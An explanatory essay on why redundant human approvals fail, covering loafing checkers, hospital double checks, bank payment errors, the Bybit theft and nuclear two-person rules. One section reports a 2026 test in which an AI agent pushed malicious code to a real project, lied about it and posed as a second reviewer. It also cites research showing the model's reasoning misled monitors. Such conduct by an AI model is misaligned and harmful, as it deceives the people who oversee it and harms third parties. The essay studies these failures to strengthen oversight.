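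That experiment measured effort but not missed failures, because the automatic system never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which it did. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and as a pair they did no better than one person. But when people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals. The loss therefore seems to come from weak motivation when nobody will know who missed which failures.

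The first checker can also be a robot. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards, some of them after a robot had checked the boards. Those working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of them.

### Sagan's argument against adding more people

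After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less secure.

An added safeguard can bring in a fault that defeats all the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2007), in *How a System Backfires*, gives the example of a spare aircraft engine, which helps if another engine stops but can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Arms Control Wonk (2009) retells a case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The US kept a B-52 bomber flying over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the crash might have caused the kind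 of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking, his name for people easing off because they expect others to do the work. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. Downer's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA knew that the shuttle's O-ring seals were unreliable, but was reassured because each had a backup.

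Norman (2004) endorses the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less*, and adds the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, but the fault could equally have been one that few of them were in a position to see.

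Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these things can happen but disputed how much they matter. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Bunn (2004) gave the most detailed reply, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn pointed out that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The table treats "effectiveness" as the chance that a guard stops an attack, and assumes that the guards succeed or fail independently.

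| Number of guards | Each addition takes off 15 points (Sagan) | Each addition takes off 15% of what remains | Each addition takes off 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible than the others, because many sites employ far more than six guards and presumably don't find them useless. Larger forces can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a very small force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. Bunn mainly argues that nobody had data on how effectiveness changes with the number of guards, and that mock attacks could provide some.

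A second guard helps even on Sagan's assumptions, so his example is a reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth approver, but not of a second one such as the deputy treasurer.

These models simply assume how much each person eases off. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives it from incentives. Suppose a request is bad with probability p, and if it gets through, every checker suffers a penalty B. There are n checkers, each with a miss rate of m, and achieving that miss rate costs a checker c(m) in effort. Each checker stops improving when the benefit of missing slightly less no longer covers the extra effort. This happens when

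p × B × mⁿ⁻¹ = −c′(m),

where c′(m) is the slope of the effort curve. Multiplying both sides by m and rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

mⁿ = −m × c′(m) / (p × B).

If halving a miss rate always takes the same extra effort, then c(m) = −k ln m for some constant k, and the right-hand side is k/(p × B), which does not depend on the number of checkers. A checker who would miss 1 per cent alone will miss 10 per cent with a partner, and the pair will still miss 1 per cent.

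The second person does help if the last few errors are much harder to find. For example, if halving the miss rate roughly doubles the effort, two checkers will miss 4.6 per cent each and 0.2 per cent together. In general, Cheng shows that extra checkers reduce the joint miss rate only if the effort curve gets steep enough as misses become rare. In the model, the checkers share the blame for a failure. If each were punished for their own misses, whatever the others did, they would have no reason to ease off, which fits Cymek's finding on individual feedback.

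### How nurses check each other's work

The most detailed evidence on double-checking in ordinary work comes from a study of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, published in 2021. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs, and explained in detail that the nurses must not tell each other what to expect. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

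Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, 1.0 per cent got an independent one and 92.5 per cent got a primed one. The remaining 6.5 per cent got an incomplete check or none.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a double check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Of these, independent | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without | 71 | 37 |
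| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double check, adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances. A value below 1 means errors were less likely with a check. Where the hospital required a check, the researchers found no significant reduction in errors or in their potential severity. The high error rates include any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing, so many of the errors may not have endangered a child.

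Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost an estimated A$2.7 million a year. These figures don't include the time nurses spent looking for an available colleague.

The study shows that a clear written policy was not enough to make nurses check independently. They made only 36 independent checks and 3,296 primed ones, yet an audit that only counted signatures would probably have reported excellent compliance. The study doesn't show that independent checks fail, because there were so few and the analysis combined them with the primed ones. Even if all 36 independently checked doses had been free of errors, the error rate among the checked doses would have fallen by less than one per 100.

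It also doesn't prove that primed checks are useless. Only 231 of these doses went without a complete check, so the estimate is imprecise. If the error rate without a check is 71 per 100, the confidence interval for the rate with a check runs from about 61 to 75. Nurses may also have skipped the check on simpler doses, which would make checking look less effective than it is. The observers classed a check as primed if the nurses shared information at even one step, so some of these checks may have been mostly independent.

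Where checking was optional, nurses who chose it made fewer errors, mainly because they got fewer doses wrong. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure tells her colleague what is worrying her, giving the colleague a specific question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and although the analysis adjusted for this, calmer conditions might still explain some of the difference.

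How often a hospital requires double checks may also matter. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes commentary on hospital safety, argues that requiring them for most doses makes them perfunctory, and recommends them only for a few high-risk drugs and error-prone tasks such as calculations. It also describes a hospital that ran four projects on adherence to independent double checks, saw no fall in medication events, and then decided to try single checks for the drugs concerned.

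### Trials with planted errors

Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks, which avoided the problem of nurses choosing when to check. The simulated patient had sepsis, and the researchers planted two errors: a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a wrong vial.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check | Expected from two independent single checks |
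|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |

Two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group caught the dose error, compared with 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. The result for the vial is much firmer. The last column of the table shows the single-check miss rate squared, which is the miss rate expected from two independent checkers. The double-checking pairs did better than this on both errors, so there is no sign here that having a partner made the nurses careless. They may have done so well by chance, given the small numbers, or because two nurses with slight doubts were readier to stop when they could talk. The experiment may understate the benefit of double-checking, since four of the 22 pairs in the single-check group chose to double-check anyway, but two-thirds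 of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose.

Checkers can do much better than this. ISMP cites two studies, from 1998 and 2001, in which independent double checks of pharmacy work detected 95 per cent of errors, and calculates that such a check could cut an error rate from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is a best case, and a study of anaesthesia in ISMP's table puts the detection rate at 58 per cent.

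Koyama and colleagues reviewed the hospital research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 studies, judged three to be of good quality, and concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. None of the studies measured harm from medication. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so we can't tell which kind of check most of the studies tested.

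PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* disputes how the review counted its best studies. The review counted one that found a significant benefit, one that found none and one that measured only compliance. PSQH counts two as favourable: the trial by Douglass and colleagues, and an observational study by Härkänen and colleagues in Finland. The disagreement is probably about the trial, which gave a clear result for the vial and an uncertain one for the dose. PSQH is right that the trial favours double checks, but one simulation with 43 pairs isn't enough to establish what happens on a ward.

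### Two errors at Citigroup

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), citing the Financial Times, both the employee handling the payment and a second official assigned to check it missed the error. A third employee caught it an hour and a half after the payment posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

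Checking this payment took no expertise. Lake (2025) points out in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that the sum was more than one and a half times the combined market value of the companies in the S&P 500. Anyone who read the amount and thought about it would have stopped the payment, so the official probably didn't take it in, whether from habit or from trust in the person who had entered it.

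The first two employees looked at the payment before it went through, whereas the third caught the error by seeing what the payment had done to the accounts. Citigroup told Lake that its "detective controls" had identified an input error between two of its ledger accounts. Someone can notice that a balance looks wrong without having seen the payment form or knowing what the clerk meant to enter, so the clerk's mistake, or the checker's trust in the clerk, is much less likely to mislead them. A third check of the same form might also have caught the error, but it could have failed for the same reasons as the second.

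The bank had made a more expensive mistake in August 2020, while handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest and sent them about $900 million. A federal court in New York found that three people had approved the payment: one entered it, another checked it and a more senior manager gave final approval. To keep the loan's principal in an internal account, as the bank intended, staff had to change three settings in the payment software, but all three people believed that changing one was enough.

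In this case the approvers may have looked carefully. They shared a false belief about the software, so each could check the settings and still think they were correct. A fourth approver with the same belief would have agreed. Someone who compared the amount about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due would have seen the problem without knowing anything about the settings.

The bank discovered the Revlon error the next day, after the money had gone, and spent two years in court over it. Checking the accounts afterwards worked for the $81 trillion error because the bank could still reverse the entry and because the error was enormous. If the clerk had typed $820 instead of $280, the balances would have looked ordinary, and finding the mistake would have required comparing the payment with a separate record of what the bank owed.

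## When all approvers rely on the same false information

Suppose a criminal breaks into the county's software for approving wire transfers. The approval screen shows the contractor's correct account number, but the software sends the bank a different one. The director and the deputy treasurer each check every digit without knowing what the other decided, and both approve the fraudulent transfer.

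A single fault that defeats several checks at once, such as this false screen, is called a common cause. A more careful look at the screen can help with inattention or priming by a colleague, but it won't help here because the account number on the screen is correct.

Let q be the share of bad wires for which the screen is false, and m each approver's miss rate on the rest. If n approvers check independently but use the same screen, the share of bad wires that all of them miss is

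q + (1 − q) × mⁿ.

If q is 1 per cent and m is 10 per cent, one approver misses 10.9 per cent of bad wires, two miss 2.0 per cent and three miss 1.1 per cent. Adding approvers or making them more careful cannot bring the figure below 1 per cent. The formula also understates the risk from malice, because it treats false screens as occasional accidents. A thief who can falsify the screen will do so every time he steals, so q is 100 per cent for his wires.

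The same problem arises wherever people rely on layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) asks whether techniques for making AI systems safe fail independently or together.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Bybit was making a routine transfer from its cold wallet, which it kept offline for long-term storage, to a wallet connected to the internet. Each of these transfers needed signatures from several employees.

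The cold wallet was a program on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program controlled the funds and would carry out an instruction only if enough people on a fixed list had signed it. Bybit required three signatures. Each signer had a secret key, typically stored on a small device. The device combined the key with the exact contents of an instruction to produce a signature, so changing any part of the instruction would make the signature invalid. Once an instruction had three valid signatures, anyone could submit it to the wallet.

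Raw instructions are hard to read, so the signers used a website run by a supplier, Safe. One signer proposed a transaction there, and the others then saw it waiting for their approval. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website. When Bybit's staff used the cold wallet, the site displayed the transfer they had planned but sent a different instruction to their devices for signing. It otherwise worked normally.

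The instruction they signed looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's own authority. This code replaced the wallet's rules with new ones that let the attackers withdraw everything. It was as if three county officials, meaning to release one payment, had signed a form giving a stranger control of the bank account.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) notes that the attackers did not break the cryptography. The signatures were genuine, and they proved that three authorised people had signed the instruction, but not that those people knew what it would do.

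Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises the account he gave two hours after the theft. He said that the web address really was Safe's, that all the signers saw the correct destination on the site, and that he had not checked the data on his signing device.

If Bybit had required five signatures, two more people would have visited the same website and seen the same harmless-looking transfer. They could have stopped the theft only by checking the transfer somewhere else. The attackers would have had no extra work, because altering one website was enough to deceive everyone who relied on it.

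### The supplier or the signers

Bybit (2025) blamed its supplier, Safe, saying that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to "totally deceive signers" and that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Safe's team, in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, accepted that the attack came through a developer's machine but said that investigators had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's source code.

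Others put more of the blame on blind signing, or approving an instruction without understanding its contents. An investigator at the analysis firm Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. In Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*, security researcher Taylor Monahan calls the attack entirely predictable because the industry has had this problem for so long.

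Checking the device might not have helped. Rivas and colleagues compared how the planned and substituted instructions would look in a common wallet program. Both were mostly long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was a field set to 1 instead of the usual 0, which meant that outside code would run with the wallet's own authority. Even a signer who understood this might have approved it, since Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. Some devices can't display even this much. Rivas and colleagues had to reconstruct what the signers might have seen, so the actual devices may have shown more or less than their examples.

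This is a general weakness of such wallets. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that engineers designed wallet signing for computers to verify rather than for people to interpret, and that users often see only fragments of what they are authorising.

Both diagnoses seem right. The break-in at Safe made the website show false information, and the signers' devices probably gave them no readable way to check it. Better security at Safe would make a false display less likely, but devices that showed transactions in readable form would help against any false display, whoever caused it. Bybit also had more control over its choice of devices than over a supplier's computers. Telling signers to be more careful would achieve little until they could read what they were signing.

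Bybit could also have used a simpler wallet. Rivas and colleagues point out that a wallet that could only make transfers would not have needed to run outside code, and could have described each request in readable terms. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, the security firm Trail of Bits likewise recommends disabling the feature the attackers used. The firm inferred Bybit's practices from outside and warns that some of its findings may be wrong.

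### What makes a source separate

*The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) concludes that requiring several signatures does not guarantee security if attackers can deceive the signers. It recommends that companies validate every transaction through multiple independent channels. Two channels are independent only if a fault that falsifies one leaves the other intact. If Zhou had opened Safe's website on a second laptop, he would have seen the same false transfer, because the attackers had altered the site itself. A second laptop would have helped if they had tampered only with his first one.

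A signing device can be a separate source of information if it has its own screen and shows what it is about to sign. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that an attacker who controls a computer might also alter wallet software running on it, so that both displays show a legitimate transaction while the user signs a malicious one. A separate device avoids this if its owner can understand what the screen shows.

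Trail of Bits recommends running a different program on a separate, secure workstation to calculate a hash of the transaction, a short code that changes if any part of the transaction changes. The signer then compares this hash, character by character, with the one on the signing device. At Bybit, the hash of the planned transfer would not have matched that of the substituted instruction, so the signers could have seen that something was wrong, but not what it was.

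The comparison with the device is essential. If the program had taken the transaction from Safe's records and a signer had only read its description, he would probably have seen the planned transfer again and felt reassured. But comparing hashes is tedious, and they would match almost every time, so people would be prone to habituation and the prevalence effect. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes giving the task to software. Several independent programs would each work out what the exact request would do, and sign it only if this matched what the user had asked for.

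European payment rules require a related safeguard called dynamic linking. The code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes. This prevents a thief from altering a payment after the customer has approved it. Bybit's signatures had a similar property, since each was valid for only one instruction, but this didn't help because the attackers had switched the instruction before anyone signed.

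If Zhou had telephoned the colleague who ordered the transfer, the colleague would truthfully have confirmed it, because Bybit did want to move the money. The device and the separate program could have revealed that the website didn't match the request. A call can instead reveal that a request doesn't match what the people concerned want, or that it rests on a false claim.

The county faces this second problem if a criminal sends it a forged invoice with his own account number. The approval screen correctly shows the number that the bank will pay, and a separate device would show the same one. To find the fraud, the deputy has to call the contractor on a telephone number that the county had before the invoice arrived, because the criminal may answer the number on the invoice.

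| Check | Bybit's false website | Forged invoice sent to the county |
|---|---|---|
| Another approver using the same screen | Sees the planned transfer | Sees a plausible account number |
| The same website on a second computer | Shows the planned transfer | Shows the same account number |
| A device with a readable screen | Shows an unexpected instruction | Shows the same account number |
| A separate program, compared with the device | Reveals a mismatch | Finds no mismatch |
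| A call to a known number | Confirms that Bybit wanted a transfer | Reveals that the account is not the contractor's |

### Requesters who write their own justification

Approvers often learn why an action is needed from the person or software requesting it. If a clerk writes that a contractor has changed banks and both approvers accept the note, they are relying on one source, even if they read it separately. A dishonest requester can also make one source look like several.

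An AI agent did this in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its model Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs.

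In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, whose maintainer had to decide whether to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the test, warned the maintainer about the code. The agent altered the code, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept pressing for approval. It also used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and supported it. According to The Record, the agent timed such endorsements to look like independent feedback.

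Two accounts supported the change and one opposed it. Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on what the two supporting accounts said about it. With the AI model Claude helping him to evaluate the code, he confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer reached the same conclusion and refused the change.

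AISI says human review and good security practice helped prevent harm, but concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is therefore restricting agents' internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In October, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. One attack that people caught doesn't show how often they would catch others, and this one might have gone differently if Demir had trusted the replies.

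An approver who reads an agent's reasoning, the text a model produces as it works out what to do, may still be misled. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly by replaying the incident in simulation with several models. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 often answered that he was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it cited a file in the project that was meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that he was simulated. All the models whose answers they analysed gave some invalid justifications, but Mythos 5 gave the most.

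An approver who accepts this reasoning will repeat the agent's error. Searching the reasoning for signs of harmful intent may not help either. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which the agent continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which the company's automated monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made the actions seem justified.

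Asking the model a direct question worked better in some conditions. The researchers added to the agent's notes up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. A neutral question may therefore reveal a danger that the agent's justification leaves out. With fewer than about four statements, however, Mythos 5 usually got the direct question wrong too, so an approver would still need evidence from outside the model, such as a test of the code or a reply from the maintainer.

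## Two people as a barrier against a malicious insider

The two-person rule is the best-known defence against a malicious insider, someone who has legitimate access and intends to misuse it. For example, an officer cannot launch a US nuclear missile alone, because the launch requires a second officer with her own training, security screening and key. The agent in AISI's test, by contrast, could invent a second reviewer because anyone can open another account.

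### The rule for nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, amended 2021) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Everyone with physical access to a weapon must first pass a screening programme for personal reliability. The two people must know the safety and security requirements and be "able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, an undated chapter of an order for its own staff, adds that each person must be in a position to detect such procedures, so a qualified technician who can't see the work doesn't count.

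Because the rule requires both people to be able to recognise a wrong step, it also requires them to pay attention. A qualified person who is asleep or reading a novel can't detect a wrong step. But an inspector can confirm afterwards only that two certified people were in the room, because there is no record of whether both were watching.

The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes how the rule worked for the two-officer crews who controlled Minuteman missiles from underground capsules during the Cold War. At the start of a shift, each officer put a personal padlock on a metal box that held the launch keys and the codes for checking orders, so neither could open it alone. If a launch order arrived, they would open the box together, compare the order with the codes and agree that it was authentic. They would then insert their keys into separate consoles and turn them at the same moment.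 The switches were 12 feet apart, according to the agency's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person couldn't turn both. A launch also required a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The Air Force later added an unlock code that the crew had to enter.

The padlocks and the distance between the switches stop an officer from launching alone, even if his partner isn't paying attention. They can't stop him from launching with a partner he has fooled, so she has to examine the order herself.

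Boredom was a problem. In *Behind Blast Doors*, Wilderman recalls crews watching television, reading novels and studying for master's degrees. Both officers had to be awake to decode a launch message, yet the deputy slept from seven in the evening until three in the morning and the commander from three until nine. Only one of them was awake for 14 hours of a 24-hour shift. The sleeping officer's padlock still protected the keys, but he would not have noticed his partner tampering with anything else.

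Competence can lapse too. In 2014 the Air Force found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, and it eventually implicated more than 90 of them. Their job was to notice each other's breaches of procedure, but many had taken part in this one or kept quiet about it. Nobody suggested that they meant to misuse a weapon.

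Wellerstein (2018), in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, quotes a 2013 instruction that lets staff depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. An insider could try to stage such an emergency, but even then the Defense Department's manual forbids anyone to use a weapon without an authenticated order. The department also concedes that its safeguards give no absolute assurance, and it relies on layers of them to reduce single points of failure.

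### Where the rule came from

The rule's origin is not entirely certain. Reiter, in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, dates it to the late 1950s and says it was meant to reduce the risk of a single deranged officer or an unauthorised civilian detonating a weapon. In this account, officials worried about control because the military had spread weapons around the world and gained more authority over them during the decade.

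Other accounts give much of the credit for the two-person rule to Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who wrote a memorandum on unauthorised detonation in October 1958. The President and the Bomb's summary of the memorandum, *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, mentions proposals for locks on the weapons and for sensors that would keep a warhead from firing without authorisation, but no two-person rule. Going by the dates, Iklé may have proposed the rule or strengthened the case for something the Air Force was already doing. The historian Alex Wellerstein's primer, *Two-man rule* (2018), lists the rule's history among the things still to be added.

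Part of the confusion may come from using one name for two practices. Reiter describes two people acting simultaneously to fire a weapon, whereas the Defense Department's manual covers any operation involving a weapon, including maintenance. The two practices may have begun at different times. The coded locks, called permissive action links, came into use from 1962. They defend against collusion, because two officers who agree to misuse a weapon satisfy the two-person rule but still don't have the code.

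### One person at the top

The rule applies to the people who handle and launch nuclear weapons, but not to the president, who alone can order their use. The president may consult the defence secretary and military commanders, but needs nobody's consent. Declassified documents show, however, that President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him.

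A launch crew checks whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise or lawful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, then training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers must refuse an unlawful order. But refusing is most realistic for senior commanders who know the circumstances. Two lieutenants underground see a short coded message, and if it is genuine, they have no evidence for judging whether the order is wise or lawful.

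Defenders of sole authority usually cite speed. Minuteman missiles take about half an hour to reach their targets, and a president facing an incoming attack might have only minutes to decide. A second approver who hesitated or couldn't be found could prevent retaliation, and an enemy who expected this might be less afraid to attack. Critics reply that this argument covers only a response to an attack already under way, since a president who wants to strike first usually has time to ask someone. Since 2016, members of Congress have introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but none has passed.

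The system has strict checks on a rogue lieutenant but no equivalent check on a rogue president. Its designers accepted that gap to avoid the refusal of a legitimate order. Whether they were right depends mostly on how likely one thinks a surprise attack is.

### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads that no one on board knew about. Major General Richard Newton presented the findings of the Air Force's investigation that October. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2008.

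The base was sending old cruise missiles away for retirement. The bomber was supposed to carry twelve of them, six under each wing, all fitted with dummy warheads, but one of the two sets of six that left the storage bunker still had its real warheads. The staff in the bunker did not properly check the missiles, and the crew that towed them away did not verify that anyone had. The control centre that cleared the move did not look up the status of that set. The aircraft's radar navigator inspected only the six missiles under the right wing, which had dummy warheads, and signed for all twelve.

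The bomber then stood overnight at Minot, and for most of the next day at Barksdale, without the guard that nuclear weapons require. About 36 hours after the missiles had left the bunker, an airman unloading the bomber at Barksdale noticed that some of them looked different. The Air Force maintained that the warheads could not have detonated because nobody had armed them.

Several groups, each with more than one person, missed an error that anyone who looked at the right missiles could see. This resembles the dependence between checkers in a hospital or a bank, because each group could assume that an earlier one had done its job. The official inquiries blamed a long decline in discipline and in attention to the nuclear mission, which would have affected all the groups.

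The case also exposes a weakness in the two-person rule, which can fail before a second person is involved if staff don't recognise that they are handling a nuclear weapon. The people at Minot thought they were moving dummies, so they saw no reason to follow the procedures for real warheads.

The Minot incident was an accident, but an insider who knew that crews were skipping these checks could have planned a theft without an accomplice in every group.

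### What a second person costs an insider

Two-person authorisation works against a single corrupt insider by forcing him to get past a second person. He has to recruit his partner, deceive her, or wait until she stops paying attention.

Recruiting is dangerous because he has to reveal what he wants. Suppose each colleague he approaches agrees with probability a, reports him with probability b, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. If he continues until someone agrees or reports him, he finds an accomplice with probability

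a/(a + b).

If one colleague in a hundred would agree to help a malicious insider and 30 would report him, his chance of finding an accomplice before being reported is about 3 per cent. He can probably improve his chances by choosing whom to ask. Among colleagues with debts and a grudge against their employer, perhaps 20 in a hundred would agree and only 20 would report him, which would give him an even chance. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether people report suspicious approaches, and it is much weaker in a workplace where nobody likes to inform on a colleague.

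In their 2014 guide to insider threats, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn managers not to assume that conspiracies are impossible. One of their cases is the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Screening may not help much against such pairs, since a test that overlooks a motive in one person can overlook it in the other.

An organisation can make collusion harder by choosing the pairs itself, but conspirators who wait long enough may still be paired. Suppose a base draws partners at random for every shift from 200 officers, two of whom are conspiring. The two have a 1 in 199 chance of serving together on a given shift. Over the roughly 300 shifts that a Minuteman officer worked in a four-year tour, they have about a 78 per cent chance of serving together at least once. They would still have needed a vote from another launch centre and,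 later, the unlock code. Each additional barrier helps most if the people responsible for it don't choose their shifts or know one another.

A malicious insider can often deceive the second approver more easily than recruit her, because she doesn't have to do anything she thinks is wrong. For example, a county finance director might tell the deputy treasurer that a wire transfer is urgent and that he has already called the contractor. If she approves it on his word, she unknowingly helps him steal the money.

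The easiest way for an insider to get a fraudulent request approved is to find a colleague who doesn't read what she approves. Suppose one colleague in ten approves everything unread, and each of the others catches nine irregularities out of ten. Honest mistakes reach these colleagues more or less at random, so about 19 per cent get through. An insider can do much better by testing people first. He sends one colleague three requests with small, harmless errors that he can explain as typing mistakes. If she approves all three, there is about a 99 per cent chance that she reads nothing, and he sends her the fraudulent request.

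An insider who knows when an approver will sign without checking can in effect authorise an action alone. The rate at which approvers miss honest mistakes can therefore badly understate the risk from malice, because a thief chooses the approver and the moment. If he works with the approver, he may not need to test whether she checks, because he can see when she is tired, rushed or on her phone.

### System administrators

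The idea extends beyond weapons. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines its purpose as denying any one person unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive "or other crucial asset". The closest equivalent to the lone officer in computing is the system administrator, who can often read, copy or delete nearly everything on the machines he maintains.

Edward Snowden was a contractor with this kind of access at the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 he copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. Within weeks the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. The agency planned to require two people to enter server rooms or move data onto removable devices. That August, Alexander also announced a plan to cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent and automate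 much of their work, a different remedy that removes people's access instead of requiring a second person.

The NSA had trouble applying this fairly simple physical rule, despite having plenty of money and an obvious motive. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general examined the reforms and found that the agency had introduced two-person controls over its data centres but had not consistently locked up server racks and other sensitive equipment. In 2018, five years after Snowden's leaks, the NSA's own inspector general reported that staff had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for data centres and equipment rooms.

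According to a 2014 NSA memorandum, a civilian colleague typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, without knowing that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. If the memorandum is right, he obtained a second person's credentials, and a two-person rule that identified people only by their passwords would have counted him as two people.

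Watching an administrator is also harder than watching a technician move a warhead. An administrator may type dozens of commands in a few minutes, and a harmful one can look much like the rest. The second person has to understand each command as it appears, or approve a written plan first and check that the administrator runs nothing else. Otherwise she is in the same position as the programmers who approved a dangerous command from a coding agent.

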